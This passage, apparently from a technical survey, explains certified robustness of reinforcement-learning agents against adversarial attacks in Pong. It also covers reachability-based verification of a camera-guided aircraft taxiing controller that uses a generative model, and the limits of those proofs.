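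Over a wide range of budgets, the certified minimum equalled the return under a PGD attack, so there was no gap between the two for that starting state. Of the eight methods tested on Pong, the penalty with a computed upper limit from Zhang and colleagues did best, but even its certified minimum was above zero only for small budgets. The certificate is also probabilistic. Each radius holds with 95% confidence, so if the search includes 20 states that the attacker can influence, the confidence that all their radii are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. More samples at each state would allow a stricter confidence level.

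### Replacing the camera with a generative model

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. Suppose x′ = 1.2x + u, the state is between 0.8 and 1, and a verifier proves that the controller's action is between −1 and −0.7 for all those states. The next state is then between −0.04 and 0.5. Repeating this for small ranges that together cover all the starting states can show that the system never leaves a safe region.

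Verifying a controller that uses a camera also requires knowing which images each state can produce. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a generative model to produce these images for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. The model takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus latent variables for other variation in the image. Joining this model to the controller produces one network that maps the state and latent variables to an action. Existing methods for controllers with few inputs can then verify the whole loop.

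The proof applies to a heavily simplified camera. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling* (2024), the earlier work reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale and replaced the original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. The joined network has four inputs, two for the state and two latent variables.

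The proof does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce, such as one with an unfamiliar shadow. It also does not cover most adversarial perturbations, because images generated from four numbers form a surface with at most four dimensions in the 128-dimensional image space, while PGD can move an image in any direction. Covering pixel attacks as well would require adding a perturbation to each generated image, giving the verifier another 128 inputs, or 216,000 at the camera's original resolution.
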